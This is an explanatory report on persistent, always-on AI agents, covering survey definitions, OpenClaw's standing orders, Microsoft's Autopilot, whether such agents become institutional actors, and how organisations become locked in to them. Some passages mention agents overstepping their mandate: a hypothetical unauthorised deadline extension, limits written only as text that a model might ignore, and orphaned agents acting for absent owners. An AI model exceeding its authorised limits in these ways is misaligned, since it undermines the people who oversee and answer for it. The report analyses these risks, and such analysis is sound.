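# Persistent AI agents and how institutions come to depend on them

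## What is a persistent AI agent, and where are such agents in use?

A persistent AI agent is an AI system that uses records from earlier sessions to decide what to do next and can act without a new request. Most such agents run on a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, connected to other software so that it can read a mailbox, fill in a form or send a message. Companies offer them for ongoing work, such as following up on unanswered email or keeping a purchasing process on schedule. Offices have run scheduled programs for decades, but a persistent agent takes its instructions in ordinary sentences and chooses the steps itself.

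An organisation that hands over work of this kind may find, after a year or two, that the agent holds the records of the work and some of the skill in doing it that staff used to have. Stopping use of the agent could then cost more or take longer than the organisation can easily bear. Much of the evidence on how this happens comes from organisations that depended on an AI model or a supplier, and less comes from persistent agents themselves, so a clear definition of a persistent agent is important.

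### From a single session to a standing job

In an ordinary chatbot session, a purchasing manager pastes in a supplier's delivery figures, gets an assessment and closes the window. The next session retains nothing from this one. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a preprint survey of the research, calls such systems episodic. The reset makes it easier to check whether the system behaves safely, because there is only one episode to examine.

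If the chatbot also keeps records, it has state, which is everything it carries from one session to the next: memories of past conversations, task lists, permissions, passwords and other credentials, schedules, and open promises to other people. It can then compare this quarter's figures with last quarter's without the manager pasting in both, but it still does nothing until she opens it.

A scheduler removes that limit. It is a small, conventional program that stores a list of jobs and starts the agent at a set time or when an event occurs, such as the arrival of an email. Each time the agent starts, it reads the stored state, does some work, records what has changed and stops. The stored state and the schedule provide the continuity, so the language model doesn't have to run in between.

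The third feature is a standing mandate, which authorises the agent to pursue a purpose within limits until the mandate expires or someone withdraws it. Unlike "Summarise these figures", which is finished once the summary exists, an instruction such as "Keep the supplier reviews on track" has no set end point, and it leaves open which messages to send, to whom and when.

### A week of supplier reviews

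Suppose the purchasing manager gives an agent that second instruction. The company is invented, but Mynavi News (2026) reported that Microsoft gives supplier reviews as an example of work for its agent. The manager writes that the agent may read the delivery records and the supplier mailbox, request missing documents and draft a scorecard for each of twelve suppliers. It may not change a supplier's rating, discuss prices or agree to new deadlines without her approval. If a figure looks very unusual, it must stop and notify her.

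| Day | What starts the agent | What it reads from its state | What it does alone | What goes to the manager |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Schedule, 8 a.m. | Supplier list, review date, last quarter's scorecards | Plans backwards from the review date; emails suppliers A, C and D for missing safety certificates | Nothing |
| Tuesday | Email from supplier A | The open request to A | Files the certificate, closes the request | Nothing |
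| Wednesday | Schedule | Last quarter's delivery times | Drafts scorecards | Supplier B's late deliveries have tripled. She replies that a port strike explains it, and the agent stores her reply |
| Thursday | Schedule, then an email from D | The open requests to C and D | Sends two reminders | D wants two more weeks, which the agent may not grant |
| Friday | Schedule, 4 p.m. | The week's entries | Compiles a summary | A proposal to lower C's rating |

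The agent sent Thursday's reminders without anyone requesting them, because of an entry it had made on Monday under a mandate that the manager may have written months before. Someone who looked only at Thursday's session would see that the reminders were correct but not why the agent sent them.

### Persistence is what counts

Ding and colleagues define an always-on agent as one whose policy (its way of choosing actions) at a given time depends on state accumulated before that time, beyond the current prompt or task. The agent in the table qualifies even if it runs only once a day for a few minutes. A program that runs without pause but wipes its records between requests does not qualify, because it retains nothing that can authorise a later action.

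Ding and colleagues give three tests for a persistent agent. The system must have an identity that survives a restart, so that it can be held accountable for what it did before. It must own durable records that it can change. It must also be able to use those records in later action, because a log that the agent never reads has no effect on what it does. Where the records have real consequences, Ding and colleagues add that the system should be able to show what information it had, when it had it and why it acted. This obligation is not one of the tests, and many systems that pass all three do not meet it.

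A model that can take in a year of correspondence at once falls outside the definition because it does not choose what to keep for next time. So does a system that looks up answers in a fixed company library, because it does not write to that library. A chatbot that remembers a user's preferences does count as always-on, even if it acts only when the user opens it. A persistent agent in the stricter sense must also be able to start work without a fresh request. This difference matters for dependence because the supplier agent keeps working while the manager is on holiday, whereas a chatbot that remembers does no work and no harm until someone opens it.

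### Six questions about a stored item

Ding and colleagues put six questions to every item of state, and Wednesday's note about the port strike is a fair test of them.

*Authority* is what permits the note to influence an action. The manager is entitled to excuse late deliveries, so the note is sound on Wednesday. If she moves to another department, it is less clear that her excuse should still affect a rating. Under Ding and colleagues' rule, a record may influence an action only if its authority is current and unrevoked. *Scope* is where the note applies, which might be only to supplier B this quarter or also to supplier F, which ships through the same port. When the agent reworks its records, it may narrow a note's scope or leave it unchanged, but it should never widen it silently.

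*Mutability* is whether an item may change, and how fast. The note about the strike should expire when the strike ends, but supplier B's tax number should stay the same, so a single expiry rule for all records would be wrong for one of them. *Provenance* is the item's source, date and processing history. Agents often compress old notes into summaries. After a few rounds, the summary might contain only "supplier B: deliveries satisfactory", with no mention of the strike, the manager or the date, and no one could then check the claim.

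Suppose it turns out that B's goods never passed through that port. *Recoverability* is whether anyone can tell which scorecards, ratings and orders relied on the note, and reverse them. *Actionability* is whether the note serves as evidence to weigh, a policy ("do not flag B"), or something close to a command. The more directly an item leads to action, the stronger its guarantees of authority, provenance and recoverability should be.

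Ding and colleagues acknowledge that the six overlap, since provenance is often the evidence for authority and scope is a limit on it. They are useful mainly because a system can handle some of them well and others not at all. Of the 435 works in the survey, 160 deal with mutability and only 72 with authority, the lowest count of the six, though work on undoing an agent's actions is rarer still. The search deliberately favoured research on governance, which makes the low count for authority harder to attribute to relevant work being missed. Labelling the works involved judgement, and a blind check on a sample found agreement of 0.74 on these labels. The counts are also of research papers, so they do not measure how well products on sale handle authority.

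One reasonable objection to this bookkeeping is that most of what an agent stores may be disposable, a wrong preference can be overwritten, and many agents serve a single user who trusts them. Ding and colleagues accept this for short-lived state, but reply that production systems also routinely accumulate credentials, permissions and lists of open obligations, which are not short-lived. The supplier agent has both kinds of state. Its strike note is easy to correct, but supplier D would already have received any promise the agent made.

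### OpenClaw's standing orders

OpenClaw is open-source software for running a personal agent, which users can host themselves. *Standing orders*, part of its documentation, describes how a user grants an agent "permanent operating authority" for defined programs. A program is one strand of work, such as a weekly report. The user writes the order in plain language in a text file, which the software loads into every new session. Each order sets out the scope of what the agent may do, the triggers that start it, the approval gates where a person must sign off, and the escalation rules for when the agent must stop and ask for help.

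The samples show how precisely a user can specify what the agent may do without approval. In one for finance, the agent analyses transactions on its own but needs the owner's approval for its recommendations, and it sends an immediate alert about any single item above $500. In one for social media, the owner must review every post for the first thirty days, after which the agent has standing approval. The developers advise users to give the agent little authority at first, extend it as trust builds, and read the agent's logs weekly.

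The four parts do not include an expiry date, so an order stays in force until someone edits the file. The limits on the agent are also written as text. A line that forbids the agent to email outsiders is an instruction that the language model might not follow, and it does not block the email from being sent. A user who wants a hard barrier needs another mechanism, such as OpenClaw's plugin hooks, which can intercept the agent's use of a tool before it takes effect.

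The order defines what the agent may do, and a separate scheduler controls when the agent acts. According to OpenClaw's *Automation*, the scheduler stores jobs, wakes the agent at the right time and can deliver the result to a chat channel. It handles one-off reminders, recurring jobs and signals from outside services. The design has been changing quickly. By November 2026 the developers had turned the older "heartbeat", a regular background check, into ordinary jobs that the user can edit or delete, and had dropped an experiment in which the software inferred commitments from conversations. OpenClaw Enterprise, a version for companies, is less far along. In mid-November, the IT commentator Quickenden (2026) noted in the blog post *Copilot Autopilot is coming* that it was still pre-1.0 software for internal pilots.

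### Microsoft's Autopilot

In June 2026, Microsoft announced Scout, the first of a category it named Autopilots: always-on agents that have their own identity and act on a user's behalf (Microsoft, 2026). Microsoft has said that OpenClaw's open-source technology powers Scout, and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, described Autopilots as "enterprise-grade Claws" (Moore, 2026, *'A new category of agents'*). By September, Microsoft was referring to the product as "Autopilot, previously called Scout", according to The Citizen's *Microsoft debuts new Copilot*. IT-Online's *Microsoft debuts new Copilot app* (2026) put the product's private preview at the end of that month.

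Autopilot's wider release began on 17 November 2026, when it started to roll out to customers in Frontier, Microsoft's early-access programme (Spataro, 2026, *Copilot at Microsoft Ignite*). Reports differ on where the rollout began. Mynavi News reports that it started with some customers in the United States, while Mint's *Microsoft launches ‘Autopilot’ AI agent, pitches human control to win enterprise trust* lists select countries, including India. Microsoft has yet to publish final prices.

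Each Autopilot has its own account in Microsoft's identity system, its own memory and tools, and a named person responsible for managing it. It also has dedicated computing capacity in the cloud, so it keeps working after the user switches off the laptop. According to Mynavi News, the agent starts set-up by reading the past thirty days of email, meetings, chats and files that the user can access, without sending or changing anything. It then proposes a plan and starts work once the user approves, according to Microsoft's *Introducing Autopilot, your personal and proactive agent* (2026). The user sets goals and routines in plain language. One of Microsoft's examples is "keeping a procurement process on track". For a task such as an expense claim, the agent fills in the web form on a remote computer and checks with the user before submitting it. Colleagues can also give the agent work by mentioning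 it in a group chat.

Autopilot differs from OpenClaw mainly in who can stop the agent and see what it did. A company's IT administrators decide who may have an Autopilot, can restrict or cut off its access, and can trace its actions because the logs record them under the agent's own identity. They can also cap its spending. Microsoft charges by use, and estimates that an Autopilot doing light work such as sorting email uses 5,000 to 10,000 credits in a month of twenty working days, while one that handles several jobs all day uses more than 40,000. When an Autopilot reaches its cap, it stops both its automated tasks and its monitoring. In the supplier example, if it reached the cap on Wednesday, no reminders would go out on Thursday, and perhaps nobody would know they were due.

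Microsoft markets Autopilot as an agent under human control, and Sergey Fayfer, a vice-president for Copilot, told Mint that the company's goal had been "to always have a human involved". Microsoft's demonstration with the expense form does involve a person. But administrators can choose whether the agent's actions are approved automatically, so how often a person is involved will depend on the customer. Most of what is public about Autopilot's behaviour is Microsoft's own description, and a few weeks of early access is too short to show which setting companies will choose.

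### How many organisations run them

People tend to confuse the number of firms that use AI with the number that run agents or persistent agents. A firm whose staff put questions to a chatbot uses AI. If it also has a system that resolves customer complaints by operating other software, but retains nothing about each complaint afterwards, it runs agents. Only a firm with something like the supplier agent runs persistent agents. A survey that asks firms whether they use AI would count all three kinds of firm alike.

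The second group includes the most striking number from late 2026. Microsoft said in November that Agent 365, its platform for administering agents, held more than 50 million of them, according to Infobae's *El plan de Microsoft ya suma 50 millones de agentes IA* (2026). This is a count of agents, and one large company can have thousands. Autopilot can account for very little of the total, since it had only just left private preview. Other products in the total may well be persistent, but Infobae's report does not show how many agents keep state or start on their own.

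Licence counts are an even less reliable measure of how widely persistent agents are used. Mint reported in June that three of India's four largest technology-services firms had together doubled their Copilot licences. But a Copilot licence does not include Autopilot, which a customer must enable and pay for separately, so a firm can double its licences without running any persistent agents. In November, Mint judged that businesses had been slow to adopt agents of any kind because they worried about security and about agents going beyond their instructions.

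A survey could count the firms that use persistent agents by asking whether any AI system in the firm keeps its own records between sessions, starts work without a request, and acts under an instruction with no end date. Purchasing managers could probably answer more reliably than chief executives. Microsoft wouldn't need a survey to count the firms that use Autopilot, because it gives every agent an identity and bills for what each one uses.

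## When does an agent stop being a tool and become an actor in an institution?

The agent in the supplier example has, in a small way, come to hold a position in the company. If the purchasing manager deleted a spreadsheet, her colleagues would lose some figures, but if she switched off the agent, supplier D would go on waiting for an answer about its two extra weeks and might not know whom else to ask.

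An institutional actor holds a continuing role in an organisation, exercises discretion in that role and has other people relying on it there, as a purchasing officer does. Software is harder to classify, and two recent definitions are too broad. Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, count a system as an actor when others must orient their behaviour around it, must treat its outputs as decisions that need a response, and cannot easily bypass it. A traffic light arguably meets all three conditions. Song (2026), in the blog post *AI and Productive Relations 2*, would treat a system as more than a passive tool if it can "create institutional consequences without a human choosing each step", which payroll programs have done for decades.

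Both criteria concern the system's effects on other people. Distinguishing an actor from a heavily used tool also requires looking at what the system decides, what information it holds, and what happens to its role over time. Five tests address these questions: discretion under a standing mandate, an identity that others recognise, knowledge that the organisation holds nowhere else, expectations that other people have of the agent, and continuity when its owner leaves.

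### The five tests

An agent has discretion if its instruction permits several courses of action and the agent picks one. The supplier agent, for instance, chooses when to remind a supplier and how bluntly. The instruction no longer explains the action, so when supplier C complains about the tone of a reminder, somebody has to judge the agent's choice, much as they would judge an employee's.

Supplier C can complain about the agent only if it can tell which agent wrote. A stable name or account lets outsiders address the agent and lets an auditor trace it. Song proposes a register that would list who controls each agent, what authority it has and how to stop it. Song adds that such a legal identity should mean "traceability, not personhood".

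An agent is hard to replace when it holds knowledge that the organisation has nowhere else. Suppose the manager explained the port strike in a chat message that the company has since deleted. The agent's note is then the only record of why supplier B kept its rating, and anyone who took over the reviews would need it. But a filing cabinet can also hold unique records, so passing this test is only weak evidence that the agent is an actor rather than a tool.

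People direct expectations at the agent when they plan around what it will do, not just what the company will do. Shi and Gong (2026), in *When Bots Join the Team*, looked for signs of this in 2,991 open-source projects on GitHub, a site where programmers work on shared code in public. They compared the year before each project adopted its first bot with the year after. The bots all followed fixed rules, and most did routine jobs such as proposing updates to outside code the project used. Among comments that mentioned bots or automation, the share that named a particular bot rose from 3% to 11%. Less often, contributors also referred to what a bot had done before, with phrases such as "dependabot keeps".

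Part of that rise is automatic, because people have little reason to name a bot that hasn't arrived. Shi and Gong also found that contributors overwrote one another's code in repeated chains much less often after adoption. But the study had no comparison group, and these conflicts had been rising just before the bots arrived, so some of the fall could be a return to normal. The naming result is more useful here because people came to treat a simple program as a particular participant with a history. An agent can therefore pass the tests of identity and expectations without having any discretion.

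The last test is what happens to the agent when its owner, the named person inside the organisation who answers for it, leaves. The agent's role belongs to the company if a successor takes it over along with its open requests, whereas a program that stops mattering when its user resigns was that person's tool. An agent that keeps running only because everyone forgot about it also outlasts its owner, but this is worse because nobody has taken over responsibility for what it is authorised to do.

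An agent changes from a tool to an actor gradually. The supplier agent gains discretion when the manager drops an approval rule, its private knowledge grows with each reply she sends, and suppliers need a few quarters to learn its habits. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Scientific American that his field has "for decades, viewed all systems as agents", some of them very simple (*AI Agents with More Autonomy Than Chatbots Are Coming*).

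A system can also score high on one test and low on another, so a total score would be misleading. Discretion and other people's expectations matter most. A system that has no discretion is equipment, however badly people need it. If other people expect nothing of the system, it is a capable tool of whoever runs it. The other three tests affect how firmly an actor is established in its role.

### From the thermostat to the supplier agent

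| System | Discretion | Recognised identity | Knowledge held nowhere else | Expectations directed at it | Continuity when its owner leaves | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | None | None | None | None | Keeps running | Tool |
| Scheduled payroll program | None | Slight | Sometimes, in old undocumented rules | Strong, but directed at the employer | Yes | Tool on which the company depends |
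| Trading algorithm | Wide, within limits | Inside the trading desk | Possibly, in its fitted settings | Few | Usually | Tool with discretion |
| Customer-service bot that forgets each case | Some | Customers know its name | None | During the chat | Yes | Borderline |
| Supplier-review agent | Some, and growing | Suppliers write to it | Growing | Growing | Only if someone takes over the mandate | Minor actor at first, established after a year or two |

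An institution can depend on a payroll program without treating it as an actor. If the program fails on pay day, hundreds of people may go without wages, but they complain to the employer, and nobody asks the program why it chose a certain figure.

A trading algorithm is still a tool, even though it may decide what to buy, when and at what price, and handle far more money than the supplier agent ever will. The firms on the other side of its trades respond to individual orders and don't expect anything from that particular algorithm next week. It would become an actor if other desks in its own firm began to plan their trades around it.

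A customer service bot has a name and can perhaps grant a small refund, but by the next day it has no record of the conversation. The company could replace it overnight without any customer noticing. If the company let it keep case histories and promise to call a customer back on Friday, it would become an actor in much the same way as the supplier agent.

In its first week, the supplier agent has little in its notes, and the manager could take the work back in an afternoon. After two years of quarterly reviews, suppliers know which documents it chases and when, and the reasons for several ratings may exist only in its state. It could still fail on continuity if the manager leaves and nobody takes over, because it will go on sending reminders on behalf of someone who can no longer correct it.

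### Why a thermostat has a mandate

*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026), a theoretical paper from the company Wyrde AI, argues that a thermostat has a mandate of sorts, though no discretion. Ferreira defines a mandate as the record of what a system may do on behalf of a principal, the person or organisation for whom it acts. A full mandate covers goals, scope, duration, tolerance for risk and constraints. A minimal one requires only that the principal created the record by an act of authorisation, that the system's behaviour on the principal's behalf originates in it, and that the principal can revoke it. Turning a thermostat's dial to 21 degrees meets these conditions, so Ferreira calls the setting a "minimal, partial mandate".

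He doesn't conclude that the thermostat is an agent. An agent also needs standing intentions, perception of its situation, a way of appraising what matters, a choice among permitted actions, and feedback that revises its behaviour. The thermostat doesn't appraise or choose, so it is only a "delegated system".

An actor differs from a tool in how much its mandate leaves open. A thermostat also has a mandate, and even a standing one, since the dial may stay at 21 all winter, but "21 degrees" has only one sensible interpretation. Ferreira describes an agent as translating its mandate into intentions, a policy on what it may do, and a profile of what matters most. "Take care of my travel" might become an intention to watch for and book trips, a cap on spending, a ban on unconfirmed bookings and a preference for punctuality. Another agent could translate the same words differently.

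Ferreira measures departures from what the mandate called for as agency loss:

loss = V(best) − V(chosen)

V is the value of an action under the mandate. "Best" is the most valuable action the agent had authority to take, and "chosen" is the action it took. If the supplier agent sends three reminders where one would have been enough, the loss is positive. If it grants supplier D two extra weeks without permission, the formula doesn't apply and the act counts as a violation, even if the extra time helps everyone. Anyone can check a thermostat's performance with a thermometer, but to judge the supplier agent, someone must first work out what the manager would have wanted. The paper contains no experiments on how reliably anyone can do that.

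The definition is loose, but it doesn't count goals that a system merely infers from the situation as a mandate. The plan that Microsoft's Autopilot proposes at set-up therefore becomes a mandate only when the user approves it.

Ferreira also distinguishes between a clock that triggers a specific action and one that only prompts the system to review the situation. The payroll program and the supplier agent may both start at 8 a.m., but the payroll program's action is already set. The agent reads its records and may then write to a supplier or do nothing.

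### Legal agent or trustee?

Software fits the legal meaning of "agent" badly. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) defines legal agency as a fiduciary relationship, meaning one that requires loyalty, in which one person agrees that another will act on their behalf and under their control, and the other agrees to do so. A program can't give that agreement. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) reports an apparent consensus that AI agents are not agents at common law, and uses the law of agency only as a way to think about them.

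In *OpenClaw Raises Questions on AI Agents Acting as Trustees* (Bloomberg Government, 2026), Winston Ma, who teaches at New York University School of Law, argued that OpenClaw's agents already match the civil-law idea of agency, because the user delegates a goal, leaves the method open and bears the consequences. He thinks their newer features resemble those of a trustee, whom he describes as a special kind of agent. A trustee has standing authority, uses discretion, owes loyalty to a beneficiary, and is accountable to people who may never have authorised the arrangement.

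Standing authority makes it attractive to compare an agent to a trustee. A trustee has duties even when no one asks for anything, and the supplier agent likewise has to notice that two certificates are missing. Either could fail in its duties by doing nothing for a week.

But standing authority doesn't separate trustees from ordinary agents as neatly as Ma suggests, because a letting agent who collects rent every month for ten years has it too. Control is the clearer difference. An agent acts under the principal's control, whereas a trustee holds property in their own name and ordinarily manages it under the terms of the trust, without daily orders. The purchasing manager can rewrite the supplier agent's mandate at short notice, so in this respect the supplier agent is much more like an ordinary agent.

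Loyalty and accountability fail because, as Ma concedes, nobody can sue an AI agent in its own name, it holds no title to assets, and its "fiduciary duty" is only a system prompt, the standing instructions that a language model receives. A beneficiary can take a disloyal trustee to court, but if a badly worded prompt leads the supplier agent to favour supplier A, supplier F has to take the matter up with the company.

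An agent most resembles a trustee when the person who gave it its mandate is gone. A trust ordinarily continues after the person who set it up dies. An OpenClaw standing order would also continue until someone edited the file, but no court would appoint a replacement for the agent or require it to produce accounts.

*Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) argues against applying agency law directly to AI agents and instead treats it as a specification of harms to avoid and goals to meet. An organisation could use trust law in the same way. It would have to arrange for loyalty, proper accounts and an orderly succession itself, because the agent can't have a legal duty to provide them.

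### The comparison with corporations

Institutions have long dealt with one kind of non-human actor, the corporation. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) treats it as the standard case of collective, legal, non-human agency, since it owns property, makes contracts and can sue in its own name. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), the philosopher Christian List gives three conditions for such a body to be an agent. It must have states that represent how things are, states that represent how it would like them to be, and a capacity to act on the two together.

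His argument that firms really are agents is based on how economists explain what firms do. They ascribe goals to a firm, and if they can't explain its behavior without doing so, they have a provisional reason to accept that it has those goals. The argument doesn't extend to the pedestrians who happen to be on a street, because ascribing goals to them as a group doesn't help explain what they do.

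The supplier agent arguably meets List's three conditions. The simplest explanation for Thursday's reminders is that the agent had a record that C and D were late and was trying to complete the files before the review. On a generous reading, a thermostat also meets the conditions, since it has a temperature reading, a target and a switch. List allows that weaker systems might be "best viewed as advanced tools", so we still need a test of discretion.

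List points out a limit to the parallel between corporations and AI systems. A corporation is made up of people and cannot act unless some of them do, whereas an AI system may need little or no human input once people have built it and set it running. A company that wanted to mislead its suppliers used to need an employee to write the letters, and the employee might have refused or told someone, but the supplier agent can write to all twelve by itself.

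A corporation can also answer for its conduct. Well-organised companies have compliance departments and ethics committees, so outsiders can challenge a decision with reasons and sometimes change it. In 2021 List thought AI systems might one day meet this standard but didn't claim that any had. Language models have since become fluent in moral argument, but an agent that gives supplier C a thoughtful reply about fairness may still treat C the same way next quarter.

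For these reasons, the supplier agent is more like a position within a corporation than a corporation itself. Its scorecards feed into decisions the company makes as a whole.

### Does calling it an actor let people off?

Suppose the agent proposes a lower rating for supplier C, the manager approves the proposal unread, and C loses a contract. If the agent is called an actor, the manager can defend herself by blaming it, which she couldn't do with a spreadsheet. She can say that it had discretion, worked under its own name, and is recorded in the log as the source of the proposal.

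Critics have raised this worry before. List recounts that a 2017 European Parliament report recommended exploring a status of "electronic persons" for robots, and that Noel Sharkey accused manufacturers of trying to absolve themselves of responsibility for their machines. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) adds to the worry by calling an AI agent an actor in society rather than a mere tool, while warning that such actors lack personhood, accountability and liability.

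Describing what something does in an organisation implies nothing about its legal or moral standing. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues call their description a "functional, not ontological, claim". List separates two kinds of personhood. Legal personhood is a set of powers and duties that the law may grant because doing so is useful, as it does for companies. Moral personhood means mattering in one's own right, and List proposes that only something with at least the potential for subjective experience can have it. The supplier agent isn't a legal person, and none of the five tests bears on whether it has experiences.

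Even where the law treats a company as a person, its directors remain responsible for their own part. List applies the same principle to AI systems and holds people responsible if they operated the system, authorised its use or designed it. In C's case, the manager operated the agent, someone above her may have authorised it to propose ratings, and a software company designed it. Song similarly holds that a firm that lets an autonomous purchasing agent select suppliers and spend money should remain responsible for the agent's choices.

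This answers the objection logically, but a manager under pressure may still blame the agent. Calling the agent an actor also doesn't settle who is liable in a harder case, where everyone involved took proper care and the agent still caused harm. List accepts that no person may then bear responsibility equal to the harm. He would permit autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if the system itself is fit to bear responsibility or a legal representative takes on full responsibility. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a published comment on his paper, objects that demanding moral AI is too onerous. It adds that transferring liability plausibly fills the responsibility gap only where there are independent grounds for holding a group responsible.

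Avoiding the word also has a drawback. If the company lists the supplier agent only as a software licence, the manager's successor inherits a login and a monthly bill, but won't learn from them that supplier D is waiting for an answer or that supplier B's rating is based on a port strike. Listing the agent as a role would let the company record both facts, along with the name of the person who is now responsible for the agent.

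## How does delegation turn into dependence?

The company in the supplier example could come to depend on its agent within three years without anyone proposing it. First the agent takes over a routine task. Other departments then build their own work on its output, the company cuts staff and budgets to match, and the agent's notes become the only full record of the work. By then, it would be expensive for the company to stop using the agent.

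This sequence is a chain of reasoning, and the invented company only illustrates it. An Australian welfare scheme that ran on fixed rules and a software team that changed programming languages are real cases relevant to parts of it, but neither involved a persistent agent.

### How the steps add up

The purchasing manager starts by handing over the reminders and the scorecards, which frees about a day of her week. She still has her old spreadsheet and remembers how to use it, so she could easily reverse the decision.

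After a few quarters, the production planners notice that the scorecards always arrive on time and in the same format, and they begin to use the delivery figures to decide how much stock to hold. The accounts department uses the ratings to decide whom to pay early. Both departments would otherwise have to collect the figures themselves, and neither needs the manager's permission to read a shared file. If she went back to her spreadsheet now, both would have to change how they work.

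Then a buyer who used to do half the reviews resigns. The finance director doesn't replace him, because the reviews are getting done, and next year's budget has one salary fewer. She would find it hard to justify paying someone to stand by in case the agent stopped. The remaining staff may also lose the skill without practice. If the manager wants to take the work back, she now has to ask for new money.

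Meanwhile, the purchasing handbook goes out of date, though nobody decided to abandon it. Whenever something changes, the manager tells the agent but doesn't update the handbook, because that is quicker than doing both. After three years, only the agent's state contains the reasons for all the ratings, the extensions the manager has approved, and the names of the suppliers who ignore email and need a phone call.

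The company does not ask what leaving would cost until the agent's provider raises its price. Before then, each person had weighed a gain to their own department that year against a cost that would come later, if at all, and would probably fall on somebody else. An annual contract review might also miss the problem. If it compares the agent's fee with the salaries the agent saves, the agent will pass every year.

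The steps also make one another more expensive to undo. Suppose updating the handbook would cost $20,000 while the buyer is still there to explain the work, and replacing the buyer would cost $50,000 if the recruit had a good handbook to learn from. If the company has neither the buyer nor a good handbook, the recruit has to piece the work together from old emails and conversations with suppliers, which might cost $200,000. Even if the finance director and the manager had each estimated the cost of their own decision correctly, the company would have expected to pay only $70,000.

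### What ties a customer to a supplier

Economists have studied the last step for decades, mostly in markets for other products. *Coordination and Lock-In* (2007), a survey of that research by Joseph Farrell and Paul Klemperer, describes how switching costs bind a customer to a seller. A customer faces these costs when changing sellers would mean repeating an investment that is useful only with the current seller, such as learning to use a program.

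Sellers have a reason to offer new customers a bargain and charge them more once they are locked in. A customer who expects this can insist on a starting price low enough to make up for the later increases. Farrell and Klemperer accept that competition for new customers can sometimes replace ordinary competition, but they think it more often weakens competition overall. Organisations face a further difficulty because the early discount helps this year's purchasing budget, while the later increase may fall to a manager who wasn't there when the contract was signed.

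Oliver Williamson's *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (1985) examines relationship-specific investments, which lose much of their value if the two parties separate. Before the purchasing company chose an agent, several AI suppliers could have competed for the contract on roughly equal terms. Three years later, the company has spent hundreds of hours correcting this agent and has connected its planning software to it, and its parts suppliers are used to writing to the agent's address. A rival can match the fee, but the company would have to repeat most of this work if it switched. Williamson called this change from many possible partners to one practical one the "fundamental transformation".

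Relationship-specific investment can make both sides dependent. An AI supplier that built special software for one large customer would also lose if the relationship ended, so each would have some leverage over the other. If the supplier instead sells the same standard agent to thousands of companies, it has invested little in any one of them, and the customer bears most of the risk.

### Putting a figure on leaving

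Exit cost is what an organisation would have to spend or forgo to stop using a system and carry on the work by other means. It is broader than the cost of switching to a rival, since the organisation might choose to go back to doing the work by hand. It has three parts:

exit cost = rebuilding + rehiring and retraining + output lost in the changeover

Rebuilding means setting up the replacement, reconnecting other systems to it and reconstructing the records. Rehiring and retraining provide people who can do the work or check it. Lost output is the work the organisation does late, badly or not at all during the changeover.

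Suppose that the company extends the agent from twelve supplier reviews to the whole of purchasing. All the figures in the table are invented.

| | After three months | After three years |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding | $60,000 | $600,000 |
| Rehiring and retraining | $10,000 | $500,000 |
| Output lost in the changeover | $30,000 | $400,000 |
| **Exit cost** | **$100,000** | **$1,500,000** |
| Largest yearly price rise before leaving pays | about $33,000 | $500,000 |

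The last row assumes that an equally good rival charges the old price and that the company plans three years ahead. Leaving saves the company the price rise in each of those years but costs it the exit cost once, so the break-even point is:

largest yearly rise = exit cost ÷ years in the plan

If the annual price rises by $40,000 after three months of use, staying would cost the company an extra $120,000 over three years, and it should switch to the rival. If the same increase comes after three years of use, it is far too small to justify switching, even though the rival's offer is just as good.

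The result depends heavily on those assumptions. If the company planned five years ahead, the largest price rise it would accept in the second case would fall from $500,000 to $300,000 a year. If instead the rival charged $100,000 a year less than the old price, the limit would be $400,000. Discounting helps the AI supplier, because the company would pay the exit cost at once but the price rises later. At a discount rate of 10% a year, with each rise paid at the end of the year, the limit goes up from $500,000 to about $603,000.

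These amounts are ceilings, and an AI supplier may stay well below them. It doesn't know exactly what leaving would cost each customer, it wants to attract new customers, and a contract may limit its prices. The ceilings also apply to errors, outages and worse terms. A company that would pay an extra $500,000 a year in fees rather than leave should, by the same reasoning, put up with $500,000 worth of these problems a year.

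The formula also assumes that money can substitute for time. If hiring and training buyers takes nine months, the company can't get them next week by spending $1.5 million. The delay hardly matters if the company is leaving over a price rise and can keep the agent running in the meantime. But some customers leave for reasons other than price or can't set their own pace, as the Pentagon's removal of Anthropic's model Claude illustrates.

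### Was it a mistake to start?

Path dependence is the idea that an early choice, even a minor one, can determine outcomes much later. The economic historian Paul David made the typewriter keyboard its standard example in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985). Typists learned the QWERTY layout because offices had QWERTY machines, and offices bought those machines because typists knew the layout. David argued that this kept an inferior keyboard in use long after the reasons for its design no longer applied.

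W. Brian Arthur gave the idea a mathematical form in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). People arrive in random order and choose between two technologies. Some prefer A and others B, but each technology becomes more attractive as more people use it. Suppose a person's preference is worth 10 points and each existing user adds one. Once A is more than 10 users ahead, even people who prefer B choose A, and B never recovers. A chance run of early arrivals who prefer A could decide the outcome. Departments in a company may choose systems in a similar way. Once planning and accounts have connected to the agent's scorecards, the warehouse has a good reason to connect too, even if another product would suit it better.

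Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed the keyboard story in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990). Much of the evidence that the Dvorak layout was faster came from a US Navy study that they considered badly flawed, and in which August Dvorak, the layout's inventor, may have been involved. A US government test in 1956 found no good case for retraining typists on Dvorak. In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995), they argued more broadly that history can shape an outcome without making it inefficient. In their view, path dependence is a real failure only if people could have known at the time that another choice was better and could feasibly have made it. They doubted that there were many such cases.

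Their criticism also applies to the supplier agent. An exit cost of $1.5 million doesn't mean the company was wrong to adopt the agent, which may have saved $2 million by then. Nor does it mean the company should leave now, because staying with a slightly worse product is sensible when switching would cost more than it gains.

But dependence is about whether the company could manage if it had to stop using the agent, and it might not manage even if the agent was a good bargain. The company could also have foreseen much of this at the time. Before leaving the buyer's post empty, the finance director could have asked how the reviews would get done without the agent. If the answer would have changed the decision, the case comes close to meeting even Liebowitz and Margolis's strict test.

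### Robodebt and the savings already in the budget

When the finance director removes the buyer's salary from next year's budget, the company counts on a saving that will last only as long as the agent does. The Australian government did something similar on a far larger scale with Robodebt, a scheme to recover supposed overpayments of welfare benefits. Robodebt can be used to test whether already budgeted savings can help keep an automated process running, although it followed fixed rules and had no language model or anything like a standing mandate written in ordinary sentences.

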